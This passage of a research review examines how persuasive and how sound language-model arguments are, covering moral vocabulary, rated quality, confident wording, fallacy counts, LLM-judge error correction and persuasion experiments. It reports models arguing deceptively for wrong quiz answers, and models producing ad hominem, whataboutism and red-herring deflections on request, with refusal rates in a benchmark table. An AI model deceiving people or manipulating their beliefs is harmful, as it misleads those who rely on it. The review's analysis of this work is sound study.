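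Carrasco-Farré measured moral vocabulary by counting words from a dictionary based on moral foundations theory, which divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, each with an opposite such as harm or cheating. Claude's arguments contained 12.1 such words on average, compared with 9.9 in people's arguments. Claude used "protect" and "suffering" much more often, while people more often used "love" and "country". A dictionary count doesn't distinguish moral uses of a word from other uses, so it would include "protect" in a description of sunscreen.

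The sample is probably smaller than it appears. The study compares 672 model arguments with 522 human ones, but 56 claims and four prompts yield only 224 model arguments, a third of 672. The reported counts of individual words are also all multiples of three. Each argument seems to have entered the analysis three times, presumably once per reader, which would make the margins of error about 1.7 times as wide as reported. The differences in grade, vocabulary and total moral words would still exceed these wider margins, but some of the smaller ones, such as those for care and sanctity, would not.

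Carrasco-Farré found almost no difference in sentiment, with average scores of 1.00 for Claude and 0.98 for people. The program adds points for positive words and subtracts them for negative ones, so a text full of both joy and grief can score the same as a calm one. The two sets of texts therefore had a similar balance of positive and negative words, but they may have differed in how much emotion they expressed.

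Claude used more moral words than people did under all four prompts, even the one for logical reasoning. This looks more like a general tendency than a tactic, but all four prompts were for persuasive text, so the study can't show whether Claude would use as many moral words in a neutral explanation. It also can't show that these words persuade anyone. They might have made the text more persuasive while the harder wording made it less so, or neither might have had any effect.

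### Rated argument quality

Argument quality covers several properties, including whether the reasons support the conclusion (cogency), whether the text would sway an audience (effectiveness) and how respectfully it treats other people. In *AI Argues Differently*, Dönmez, Maurer and colleagues (2025) scored 27 such features with classifiers trained on existing collections of rated arguments. They took 13,498 posts from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to change it. For each post, they compared the most and least upvoted direct comments with replies by GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

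On scales from 0 to 1, the models' replies averaged 0.31 higher than human replies for impact, 0.24 higher for effectiveness and 0.18 higher for cogency. They were also more explicitly respectful. Human replies scored 0.35 higher for referring to others in the discussion, and they more often asked for reasons and expressed negative emotion. The human averages include the least upvoted comments, so the models probably look better than they would against good human replies alone.

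In one example, the original poster argued that automation would make human beings pointless. A Reddit user replied that in the 1930s Keynes had predicted a 15-hour working week, yet people now work longer than ever. GPT-3.5's reply was that automation could create jobs in industries nobody can yet imagine. The classifier scored the human reply 0.23 for impact and GPT-3.5's reply 0.99, though many readers would prefer the reply with the specific failed prediction. Dönmez and colleagues call these scores noisy proxies and leave open whether people would find the models' replies more persuasive.

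Researchers can also judge argument quality by formal rules. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) staged 192 debates between people and models on a UK political topic. Crowd workers compared the debaters in pairs, and software separately determined the winner under a formal theory of persuasion dialogues. Models dominated the crowd's ranking but did substantially worse under the formal rules, where people remained competitive. The reliability of the formal result depends on how well the theory defines what counts as answering an argument, but the gap shows that a high rating from readers is weak evidence of sound reasoning.

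Language models may not be reliable raters of argument quality. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan found that models could sway participants and audiences in debates but failed to show that they understood deeper features of those debates, such as the quality of the arguments.

### Style against evidence in older models

*Auditing Counterfire* (Verma, Jaidka and Churina, 2024) collected 32,000 counter-arguments to ChangeMyView posts. Most came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Koala and PaLM 2, or from versions of GPT-3.5 and Koala fine-tuned on such arguments. The prompts supplied evidence from Wikipedia and newspapers and asked for one of three styles: a plain style that used the evidence convincingly, a "justification" style that reported facts and sought common ground, or a "reciprocity" style that asked questions to draw out the reader's opinions.

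Verma and colleagues concluded that adding style reduced the use of evidence. They measured content by how many words a counter-argument shared with one written by a person, on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-3.5, this overlap was 0.33 in the plain style and 0.17 in each of the others, but an automatic quality score rose from 0.74 for plain arguments to 0.81 for justification. The overlap measure is crude because an argument can present the same facts in different words. The justification prompt may also have failed to produce its intended style, since a classifier detected about as much justification with it as without it.

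The researchers then collected about 10,000 rankings from 1,879 people, who generally preferred human counter-arguments to GPT-3.5's. The paper also concludes that readers preferred the more conciliatory reciprocal style to justification, but its printed averages contradict this. On a scale where lower is better, GPT-3.5's reciprocal arguments averaged 2.93 and its justification arguments 2.56. Either the paper lists these figures in the wrong order or the conclusion is mistaken. The 2025 version of the study, *“Reasoning” with Rhetoric*, adds newer models such as GPT-4o and finds that readers prefer stylized counter-arguments to the models' original ones.

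By contrast, crowd workers in *I understand your perspective* (2026) overwhelmingly preferred model replies to ChangeMyView comments that had changed someone's opinion. The prompts may explain the difference. Verma and colleagues suspect that their instructions to cite evidence led GPT-3.5 to write essays that did not engage with the reader. Both studies asked people which text they preferred, which is different from measuring whether a text changed their minds.

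### Persuasion and ordinary model prose

Most of these comparisons mix two differences, because the model-written texts come from a different kind of writer and also from a prompt that asks for persuasion. Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, partly separate the two. Their Persuaficial benchmark contains about 65,000 texts in six languages, based on persuasive passages that people wrote in news articles, diplomatic posts on X and ChangeMyView. Four models each produced four versions of every passage:

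- a paraphrase with the same level of persuasion
- a rewrite with subtler persuasion
- a rewrite with stronger persuasion
- a new persuasive text based on a one-sentence summary

For 1,500 English passages, the researchers measured how 196 linguistic features changed between the original and each version. They report the changes as Cohen's d, which here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. A value of 0 means no average change, and a value of 1 is large by the usual standards. One of the biggest changes was in the number of different content words (words that carry meaning, such as nouns and verbs) as a share of all words:

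| Model | Paraphrase | Subtler | Stronger | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.95 | Not among its top five features |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.87 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.90 | 1.02 | 1.23 | 1.34 |

The paper gives identical values for Gemma's and Gemini's subtler rewrites on all five features it lists, which may be a copying error, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on these values. Most of the change already appears in the paraphrases, where the models were told to keep the level of persuasion the same. Dense, varied wording is therefore mainly a feature of model prose, although prompting for stronger persuasion increases it.

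Other features depended more on the instruction. The stronger rewrites contained more comparatives and superlatives, such as "more" and "best". The subtler ones used "might" more often and tended to use plain statements rather than exclamations or rhetorical questions. When models wrote new texts from a summary, they used more commands. These features are the most likely to be marks of persuasion itself, but Modzelewski and colleagues do not claim to have isolated features specific to persuasion. The comparison would be stronger if the models had also rewritten neutral passages.

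Syntactic complexity differs from readability in that it concerns only how a sentence is built, such as whether it inverts the usual word order, as in "Never have we paid so much." Such inversions were more common in the human passages. Together with Carrasco-Farré's result, this suggests that model-written arguments can be harder to read because of their vocabulary, even though their sentence structures are fairly simple.

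Dönmez and colleagues found that the type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total, was 0.20 lower in the models' replies than in human comments. This seems to contradict the finding about varied wording, but the ratio falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat. The Persuaficial rewrites averaged 79 to 87 words, close to the originals' 72, so length had little effect on that comparison. Length probably had a larger effect on ChangeMyView, where a short human comment could be compared with a reply of several hundred words. The models in the ChangeMyView study were also older and mostly smaller.

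Model prose is recognizable outside arguments too. A simple classifier using Dönmez and colleagues' linguistic features, retrained for each kind of text, distinguished human from model writing with 94 percent accuracy for Reddit stories and 88 percent for ChangeMyView comments. Models also have habits of structure and content. Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) found in *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?* that ChatGPT's arguments on ethical topics followed a consistent structure and relied on formulaic expressions. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared human and model essays on 195 New York Times debates. It found that 65.3 percent of people's main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'.

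Persuaficial also shows how wording affects automatic detection. The researchers had four models flag persuasive texts and scored the models with F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are persuasive with the share of persuasive texts that are flagged. Compared with the human originals, scores were on average 5.3 percent higher for the stronger rewrites and 20.4 percent lower for the subtler ones. On English news, GPT-4.1 Mini's score fell from 0.74 to 0.40 when the persuasion was subtler. Trained annotators judged nearly all of a sample of the generated texts to be persuasive, but the researchers did not measure whether the texts changed readers' opinions. Some of the subtler texts may have escaped detection because they contained less persuasion.

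### Confident wording in an incentivized quiz

Writers can also adjust how certain they sound. Hedges such as "maybe" weaken a claim, boosters such as "deeply" strengthen it, and maximizers such as "completely" make it absolute. The most detailed test of these words is in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, a study by Liu, Salvi, Schoenegger and colleagues that first appeared in 2025.

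In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions about trivia, illusions and future events, and could earn money for correct answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders could earn money when the quiz taker chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

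| Persuader argued for | Followed Claude | Followed a person | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 |
| Both combined | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 |

These rates include people who would have chosen the assigned answer anyway, so the comparison with people who worked alone is more informative. That group got 70.2 percent right. Truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it came from Claude and by 7.8 when it came from a person. Deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1 points when it came from Claude and by 7.8 when it came from a person. Since people who worked alone were already mostly right, accuracy had more room to fall than to rise.

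A follow-up compared DeepSeek v3 with the human persuaders from the main experiment, using the question types that appeared in both. DeepSeek was no better than people at arguing for right answers, but quiz takers more often chose the wrong answers it argued for (34.7 percent, against 28.2 percent for human persuaders).

Claude's advantage was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed at least 80 percent confident in a right answer that Claude argued against, they followed Claude less often (60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6). Human persuaders showed no such decline. By contrast, participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned to distrust an unhelpful model only if they were shown the correct answers. Those questions were harder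 (average accuracy in a pretest was 47 percent), so people could rarely catch the model's mistakes unaided.

Claude wrote an average of 70 words per question, DeepSeek 51 and people 14. Claude's text had a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 8.2, compared with 3.5 for people, who wrote sentences of about five words. Claude 3 Opus's text had a grade of 13.3 in Carrasco-Farré's study, so the format of a text can affect readability more than whether a person or a model wrote it. Claude used fewer hedges and boosters than people relative to text length, but more maximizers.

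### What the mediation analysis can show

Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to examine whether these differences explained Claude's advantage. The method splits an effect into a part that runs through some intermediate feature, here the use of maximizers, and a remainder. It estimates two steps:

- *a*: how much having Claude as the persuader changes the density of maximizers
- *b*: how much compliance rises with maximizer density among people with the same kind of persuader

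The indirect effect is the product *a* × *b*. Claude's maximizer density was 0.15 higher than people's, and each additional unit of density was associated with 10.4 points more compliance, so maximizers account for about 1.5 points of Claude's advantage. Hedges and boosters had no clear indirect effect, because neither predicted compliance.

When the researchers included maximizers, hedges, boosters, word count and sentiment in one model, only the indirect effect of maximizers remained statistically significant, at 1.4 points out of a total of 7.9. The estimate for word count was larger, at 4.8 points, but very imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from −1.4 to 10.9. Claude almost always wrote much more than people did, so the data can't easily separate the effect of length from the effects of other differences between Claude and people. The analysis gives clearer evidence that maximizers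 had a small effect than that length had any effect, but it does not show that maximizers mattered more.

Random assignment supports a causal reading of step *a* but not of step *b*, which is only a correlation because nobody randomly assigned maximizers. A persuader with a strong argument may write "definitely" more often, and the argument rather than the word may convince the quiz taker. The program also ignored context, so it counted the "completely" in "not completely" as a maximizer. Liu and colleagues did not preregister the analysis, and they warn that maximizers may be a proxy for something unmeasured. Another reason for caution is that DeepSeek used more maximizers than Claude but was less persuasive.

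Later evidence points to the quantity of information instead. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that models lost their advantage over coached debaters when the models had to write messages of human length at human speed. The models could still sound certain under these limits, so a confident tone alone was evidently not enough to beat these opponents. Maximizers might still help in a quiz, where a stranger's confidence is one of the few clues to the right answer.

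Models also don't seem to write in a confident tone in every setting. On debates with two clear sides in *Argument Collapse*, models took a strong position in 63.4 percent of the essays they wrote from a plain prompt, while people did so in 76.1 percent of theirs. Claude may have sounded certain in the quiz largely because it had an answer to defend. A direct test of that certainty's effect would have one model give every reader the same arguments, with the maximizers removed for a random half.

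## Counting fallacies in arguments written by models

An argument can sound certain and score well for quality even when its reasons don't support its conclusion. Researchers have to examine the reasoning itself to find out how often this happens in model-written text. The earliest work did this by hand on a single article. Later studies use a language model to judge the arguments. It can cover thousands of them, but its mistakes distort the counts.

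### A close reading of GPT-3

In September 2020 the Guardian published an opinion piece by GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on why people have nothing to fear from artificial intelligence. Hinton and Wagemans (2023), in *How persuasive is AI-generated argumentation?*, assessed its arguments with a procedure designed for human ones. The analyst works through four steps:

1. Rewrite the passage as "conclusion, because premise" and identify the type of argument, such as an argument from authority or from similarity.
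2. Ask whether the argument is relevant to the topic and whether its conclusion adds anything to the premise.
3. Ask whether the premise is acceptable and whether it supports the conclusion.
4. Check that the wording is clear and that terms keep the same meaning throughout.

An argument has to pass every step. The third step works much like Walton's critical questions.

Nine of the article's 17 paragraphs contained an argument. Hinton and Wagemans set aside two that repeated others and two that argued against the article's main claim, then analysed the remaining five:

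| Argument in reduced form | Verdict |
|---|---|
| People need not worry, because they have nothing to fear | Circular |
| AI needs attention, because other living things do | Weak comparison, since an AI has no emotional needs |
| I am a servant of humans, because I only do what they program me to do | Acceptable |
| This article contributes to the debate, because an American reader said so | Weak authority |
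| Robots need rights, because we have rights | Off topic, and it is unclear who "we" are |

The acceptable argument would still reassure few people, because a machine that serves some humans can harm others. The argument from authority is even worse than the verdict suggests, because GPT-3 presumably made up the American reader, and the remark it attributed to this reader was only that the writing was entertaining.

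GPT-3 could therefore produce several familiar forms of argument, but the premises usually gave little support. This result is now mainly of historical interest, and five arguments are too few to estimate a rate. The Guardian's editors also assembled the article from eight outputs and removed much irrelevant text, so GPT-3's unedited arguments were probably weaker.

### Fallacy rates for three models

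Mouchel and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, so they could count fallacies in many more arguments. They asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and small versions of Llama 2 and Mistral to argue for or against claims on 100 topics, such as whether to ban factory farming. For each argument, GPT-4 either chose a fallacy type from a list or answered that none applied. The team then repeated the test with a prompt that defined logical fallacies, gave two examples and told the models to avoid them.

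| Percentage of arguments | Llama 2 | Mistral | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain prompt: any fallacy** | 55 | 38 | 21 |
| Circular reasoning | 29 | 21 | 3 |
| Faulty generalization | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| All other types | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| **Prompt with definition and examples: any fallacy** | 21 | 18 | 14 |
| Circular reasoning | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Faulty generalization | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| All other types | 7 | 8 | 8 |

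Circular reasoning accounts for most of the differences between the models. Without it, the rates under the plain prompt would be 26 percent for Llama 2, 17 percent for Mistral and 18 percent for ChatGPT. It also accounts for 24 of the 34 points by which Llama 2's rate fell with the second prompt, and for 19 of the 20 points by which Mistral's fell. Faulty generalization, ChatGPT's most common fallacy, declined much less.

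The study deals with very short arguments, between five and 20 words long in its main dataset. A model that has one sentence to defend a ban on factory farming may do little more than say that factory farming is wrong. Readers would disagree about whether this is circular or just thin. When the researchers gave Llama 2 relevant passages from Wikipedia, its rate of circular reasoning fell from 29 to 12 percent, which suggests that the problem was partly a lack of material.

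With only 100 arguments per model, the margin of error is about eight to ten points either way. Llama 2's improvement is much too large to be chance, but ChatGPT's fall from 21 to 14 percent could be. The rates also come from arguments about a sentence long. A longer reply has more room for fallacies, so the 21 percent doesn't estimate the share of ChatGPT's everyday answers that contained one.

The counts of each fallacy type are less certain than the total number of fallacies. Before asking people to accept or reject GPT-4's labels, Mouchel and colleagues had three people independently assign each of 200 arguments to one of the 13 types or to "not a fallacy". Two or more agreed in only 47 percent of cases.

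### Training a model to avoid fallacies

Telling a model to avoid fallacies works only while the instruction is in the prompt. Mouchel and colleagues also trained Llama 2 and Mistral to avoid them. They first fine-tuned each model on 1,968 arguments that they assumed to be sound. ChatGPT wrote four fallacious counterparts to each argument, giving 7,872 pairs. Preference training on these pairs made the models more likely to produce the sound version and less likely to produce the fallacious one.

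Ordinary preference training treats all fallacies alike. The team's own method, called FIPO, adds a second task in which the model has to identify the type of fallacy. The quantity that training minimizes (the loss) is

total loss = preference loss + λ × classification loss,

where λ sets the weight of the second task. The classification loss is larger when the model misidentifies a type that is common in the training data, so the model has more to gain from learning the common fallacies. The researchers chose λ = 0.3, because higher values removed more fallacies but made the arguments worse.

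In a test of 400 arguments, GPT-4 found fallacies in 34.5 percent of those written by the fine-tuned Llama 2. Preference training reduced this to 28 percent, and FIPO reduced it to 17 percent. The rates for Mistral were 32.5, 30 and 19.5 percent. FIPO's improvement depended on weighting by frequency, since adding the classification task without it gave Llama 2 a rate of 29 percent.

Nearly all of Llama 2's improvement came from a drop in faulty generalization, from 27.5 to 7 percent. But on 100 topics from a different source, faulty generalization went from 17 to 18 percent. The total fallacy rate on those topics still fell from 58 to 45 percent, mainly because irrelevant arguments disappeared, but a method that used no information about fallacy types did just as well, at 44 percent. FIPO seems to have trained Llama 2 to avoid faulty generalizations on one collection of topics more than to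 judge in general when a generalization is justified.

The scoring may also overstate the method's benefit. ChatGPT wrote the fallacious examples and GPT-4, a model from the same company, judged the results, so Llama 2 may have learned to avoid phrasing that GPT-4 associates with fallacies. Human annotators did see some improvement, however, preferring the argument written after FIPO in 46 percent of comparisons and the one written before it in 23 percent. Preference training can also make fallacies more common if it rewards human approval and people approve of fallacious answers.

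### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The rates above are the shares of arguments that GPT-4 flagged as fallacious. They can differ from the true shares because a judge misses some fallacies and flags some sound arguments, and these errors cancel out only by chance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this correction from the judge's two error rates.

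Let θ be the true share of fallacious arguments, *s* the share of real fallacies that the judge catches and *f* the share of sound arguments that it wrongly flags. The flagged share *p* then has two parts:

p = s × θ + f × (1 − θ).

Solving for the true share gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

Suppose a judge flags 21 percent of arguments, catches 80 percent of real fallacies and wrongly flags 15 percent of sound arguments. The last two rates are made up for illustration. The true share of fallacious arguments is then (0.21 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) = 0.092, or about 9 percent. Of 1,000 arguments, 92 would be fallacious, and the judge would catch 74 of them. It would also flag 136 of the 908 sound ones, so nearly two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

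The result depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, especially when the judge flags few arguments. The table keeps the assumption that the judge catches 80 percent of real fallacies:

| Flagged by the judge | True rate if *f* = 5% | *f* = 10% | *f* = 15% | *f* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21% (ChatGPT) | 21% | 16% | 9% | 2% |
| 38% (Mistral) | 44% | 40% | 35% | 30% |
| 55% (Llama 2) | 67% | 64% | 62% | 58% |

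If the judge is equally accurate on all three models, Llama 2 ranks worst and ChatGPT best in every column. But ChatGPT's true fallacy rate could be from 2 to 21 percent. As models improve and fallacies become rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags, so the raw count becomes less informative about the model.

The correction can even give an impossible answer. GPT-4 flagged 14 percent of ChatGPT's arguments under the second prompt, so a false-alarm rate of 15 percent would put the true rate slightly below zero. Either the real false-alarm rate was lower or chance produced unusually few flags.

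To estimate *s* and *f*, researchers need a sample that people have labelled independently, with enough of both fallacious and sound arguments. Mouchel and colleagues' check does not provide either rate, because it combines flagged and unflagged arguments in a single agreement figure. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, since the denominator *s* − *f* is then close to zero. If a judge catches 60 percent of fallacies and wrongly flags 40 percent of sound arguments, a one-point change in the flagged share moves the estimate by five points. The paper also notes that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge behaves the same way on all of them, which might not hold if, for instance, GPT-4 were less likely to flag polished prose.

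Researchers can avoid estimating the two rates separately by starting with the fallacy rate that people found in the labelled sample. In the simplest version, they then add the judge's flag rate on the full set minus its flag rate on that sample. If people found fallacies in 10 percent of the sample, and the judge flagged 22 percent of the sample but only 21 percent of the full set, the estimate is 10 + (21 − 22) = 9 percent. A refined version, PPI++, multiplies the difference between the flag rates by a factor chosen to reduce random error.

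In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) tested fallacy detectors on 150 sound and 150 fallacious arguments, mostly from Reddit. When asked only whether an argument contained a fallacy, two Llama 3 models wrongly flagged 54 to 74 percent of the sound ones. Longer, optimized prompts made them much more accurate. The test was deliberately hard, since about 60 percent of the sound arguments contained phrases such as "therefore" or "experts say" that detectors often associate with fallacies.

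Singh lowered a smaller classifier's false-alarm rate from 64 to 26.7 percent by adding 703 pairs of similar arguments to its training data. In one pair, the sound argument is that a man who has not eaten for 12 hours is probably hungry, and the fallacious one is that he must be a terrible guitar player. A classifier can't tell these apart by looking for the word "so". Even a rate of 26.7 percent would be too high for a count that isn't corrected for false alarms.

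GPT-4 flagged only 21 percent of ChatGPT's arguments as fallacious, so its false-alarm rate on them can't have been as high as that of the Llama judges. But GPT models may be unreliable at identifying the type of fallacy. *The Facts Speak for Themselves* (2025) found that three of them struggled to classify even textbook examples, and adding theoretical explanations to the prompt did not help.

### Newer models and human writers

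No published study appears to count fallacies in ordinary, unprompted arguments by models from 2025 or 2026, or to code comparable arguments by people and models for fallacies. It is therefore unknown whether current models commit more fallacies than people do. Today's best models probably have a lower rate than Llama 2, since ChatGPT, a much weaker model than they are, had a low rate, but this is a guess.

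The closest work to a count of fallacies in model-written arguments is Jose and colleagues' comparison of propaganda techniques, which did not count fallacies as such. Counting cues to cognitive biases in Reddit comments also cannot replace examining the reasoning.

Mouchel and colleagues could have used their original dataset as a rough human baseline. People wrote the arguments in it, but the team assumed that these were free of fallacies instead of having GPT-4 judge them as it judged the models' arguments. If GPT-4 had flagged 20 percent of them, ChatGPT's 21 percent would have looked similar to the human rate.

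A proper comparison would also have to hide who wrote each text. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), 505 people and three models judged fallacious comments with different source labels. People were more easily fooled by comments labeled as written by a person, while the models' judgments were more stable. People also rated hasty generalizations (another name for faulty generalizations) and false dilemmas as more logical than several other fallacies. Untrained coders might therefore miss many faulty generalizations, the most common type in ChatGPT's arguments.

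### Fallacies on request

The evidence is better on whether recent models will write fallacies on request. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, asked four models to deflect from claims without answering them, and collected 23,990 outputs. The study covered three fallacies (whataboutism, ad hominem and red herring) and 80 claims, which ranged from established facts to contested opinions and falsehoods. Two smaller models judged the outputs without being told which model had written them.

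| Percentage of outputs | Refused | Named the fallacy | Produced it without a label or disclaimer | Contained any fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3 | 51.2 | 0.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8 | 33.0 | 14.4 | 47.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3 | 19.3 | 79.9 | 99.6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1 | 31.4 | 68.9 | 99.9 |

Claude and GPT-5.5 refused about equally often, but when Claude complied, it almost always named the fallacy. In about a quarter of all its outputs, it added disclaimers that undercut the deflection. GPT-5.5 produced unlabelled fallacies more than 40 times as often as Claude. A label warns the person who made the request, but that person can delete it before passing the text on. Kanke leaves open whether labelled fallacies do less harm.

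Refusal depended more on the wording of the request than on the claim. Averaged over models and wordings, refusal rates for individual claims ranged only from 19.3 to 30.3 percent. The truth of the claim had some effect on Claude, which refused 54.3 percent of requests to deflect from established facts and 38.7 percent of those about contested opinions. In eight outputs, it said it was refusing because the claim was true.

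The models favoured different fallacies depending on whether they had a list to choose from. When they could pick any of the three, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok favoured ad hominem, while GPT-5.5 used all three about equally. When a request named no fallacy, most of the fallacies they produced were red herrings. This is understandable, because changing the subject is the most direct way to avoid a claim and requires neither an opponent to attack nor a comparable wrong to point to.

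Kanke also reports that Claude and GPT-5.5 often substituted a different fallacy for the one requested, since their output matched the request in only 52.7 and 42.2 percent of cases. This conclusion looks mistaken. The reported refusal rates imply that Claude complied with about 52.6 percent of requests that named a single fallacy, and GPT-5.5 with about 41.8 percent. The closeness of these compliance rates to the match rates suggests that Kanke counted refusals as mismatches. If so, both models nearly always produced the requested fallacy when they complied.

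The two judges agreed almost perfectly on refusals (kappa 0.97) but less well on red herrings (0.68). No humans checked the labels, so the judges may share some errors. The benchmark measures what models do when someone requests a fallacy, not how often they reason badly when asked for an honest argument.

### Human-like mistakes in logic problems

A model may also commit a fallacy without being asked to, because it reasons badly. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, examined whether models make the same logical mistakes as people. They used the erotetic theory of reasoning, which holds that people treat possibilities as candidate answers to a question. In this theory, people keep the possibility that best fits new information and often drop the others too early.

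A card problem shows how this goes wrong. Either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does Mary have an ace? In earlier research, 60 percent of people said yes, because Sally's king fits the first possibility. But Sally could also have a king if the second possibility is true, so the answer is "not necessarily".

The researchers used software to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacious answer. They set these in unfamiliar stories, such as an alchemist's notes on the properties of strange substances, so that models could not rely on remembered examples. For each problem, they asked the models what followed, if anything, and told them that the answer might be nothing. The 38 models ranged from an early version of Mistral 7B to GPT-4.5. Software checked whether each answer followed logically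 and, if it did not, whether it matched the predicted human mistake.

The main measure was the share of a model's wrong answers that matched the prediction. This share tended to be higher for models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.36, with many exceptions. It was 0.49 among the 19 models with estimates of the computing power used to train them.

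A model can have a higher share of human-like errors without making more errors. Suppose two models each get 60 of 100 problems wrong. If 12 of the lower-rated model's errors and 24 of the higher-rated model's match the human pattern, their shares are 20 and 40 percent, but the models are equally accurate. The study found roughly this pattern. On average, models answered 40.6 percent of the problems correctly, and accuracy had essentially no correlation with their Arena ratings. The study also found no significant relationship between the ratings and the proportion of all answers that were human-like fallacies.

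The order of the premises affected the models as it affects people. Reversing it corrected between 20 and 88 percent of a model's fallacious answers, and the effect was statistically significant for most of the models. Since order does not affect what follows logically, these models were evidently responding to how the problem was presented as well as to its content.

The study does not explain why stronger models' errors are more human-like. Richardson and colleagues suggest that those models may have trained on more examples of faulty human reasoning, or that training on human feedback makes models reason in similar ways. Accuracy may not stay flat in newer models, since one model in the study answered 91.7 percent of the problems correctly and every reasoning model had a tight limit on how much it could think. The problems are puzzles with no reader to persuade, so the results don't show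 how often fallacies appear in persuasive text. They suggest which fallacies to look for, and those that come naturally to people may be especially hard for human readers to notice.

### Fallacies that readers miss

Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested whether emotional language makes fallacies harder to spot. They took 200 fallacious arguments from educational websites, such as the claim that ferrets must make wonderful companions because more and more people keep them. Four models rewrote these into 800 more emotional versions with the same reasoning, by swapping in loaded words, adding a vivid image or telling a personal story. For each of the 1,000 arguments, three people chose from five fallacies or "none", named the emotion they felt most strongly and rated how convincing the argument was.

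People's F1 score for identifying the fallacies fell from 0.563 on the originals to about 0.48 on the emotional versions, a relative drop of 14.5 percent. Loaded words from Qwen3 32B reduced it the most, to 0.380. Longer additions generally reduced it less, perhaps because an extra sentence leaves the original argument intact, while loaded words change the argument itself.

The score falls even when someone notices that an argument is faulty but chooses the wrong type of fallacy, so the drop does not necessarily mean that people believed the arguments were sound. Overall, people labelled about 87 percent of the arguments as fallacious. Some of the decline may also come from the rewriting. In a preliminary check of eight models and four methods, the rewrites preserved the original fallacy in only 89 percent of cases. The team then selected the models and methods that preserved it best, but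 any remaining changes would make a correct answer count as wrong.

Emotional framing raised the arguments' convincingness ratings by only 0.04 standard deviations, and the average rating across all arguments was only 1.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings depended much more on whether readers saw a fallacy. Arguments in which they saw none scored 0.9 standard deviations above average, while those they labelled as circular reasoning, the next most convincing category, scored only 0.11 above.

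This is a correlation, and the causation could run in either direction. Readers may find an argument convincing because they see nothing wrong with it, or they may look less closely for faults when they already accept the conclusion. All the arguments came from a collection of fallacies, so the ratings cannot show whether sound arguments persuade more than fallacious ones that go unnoticed. Readers who felt fear or sadness were the worst at identifying fallacies, with scores of 0.283 and 0.337, compared with 0.437 for those who felt no emotion. They also rated the arguments as more convincing. Readers who felt enjoyment gave similarly high ratings but identified fallacies best, with a score of 0.528, so an emotional response to an argument does not always stop people from noticing its faults.

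## Fact-checking what models say in persuasion experiments

Fallacy counts don't measure whether an argument's evidence is true. In several recent experiments, researchers checked the models' factual claims and measured how much each conversation changed someone's opinion. Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but the models that made the most claims also tended to get a larger share of them wrong.

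### How the largest experiment worked

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran three experiments with adults in the UK. Each participant rated a political position on a 0–100 scale, explained the rating in writing, chatted with a model instructed to argue for the position, and then rated the position again. The 707 positions were balanced between left and right and covered subjects such as healthcare, immigration and housing. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part in more than one, so the number of individuals was 42,357.

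A conversation could last from two to ten turns. Participants could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

The 19 models ranged from a version of Qwen 1.5 small enough for a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. For each conversation, the researchers randomly chose one of eight instructions:

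- information: present many facts and pieces of evidence
- deep canvassing: draw out the user's views and listen before arguing
- storytelling: share personal experiences and build a narrative
- norms: show that other people agree, especially similar or important ones
- moral reframing: connect the position to the user's own moral values
- debate: combine rhetorical devices from debates in the UK Parliament
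- free choice: use any or none of these strategies
- plain: just be as persuasive as possible

GPT-4o graded a random sample of 1,000 conversations and found that the models mostly used the strategy they had been told to use.

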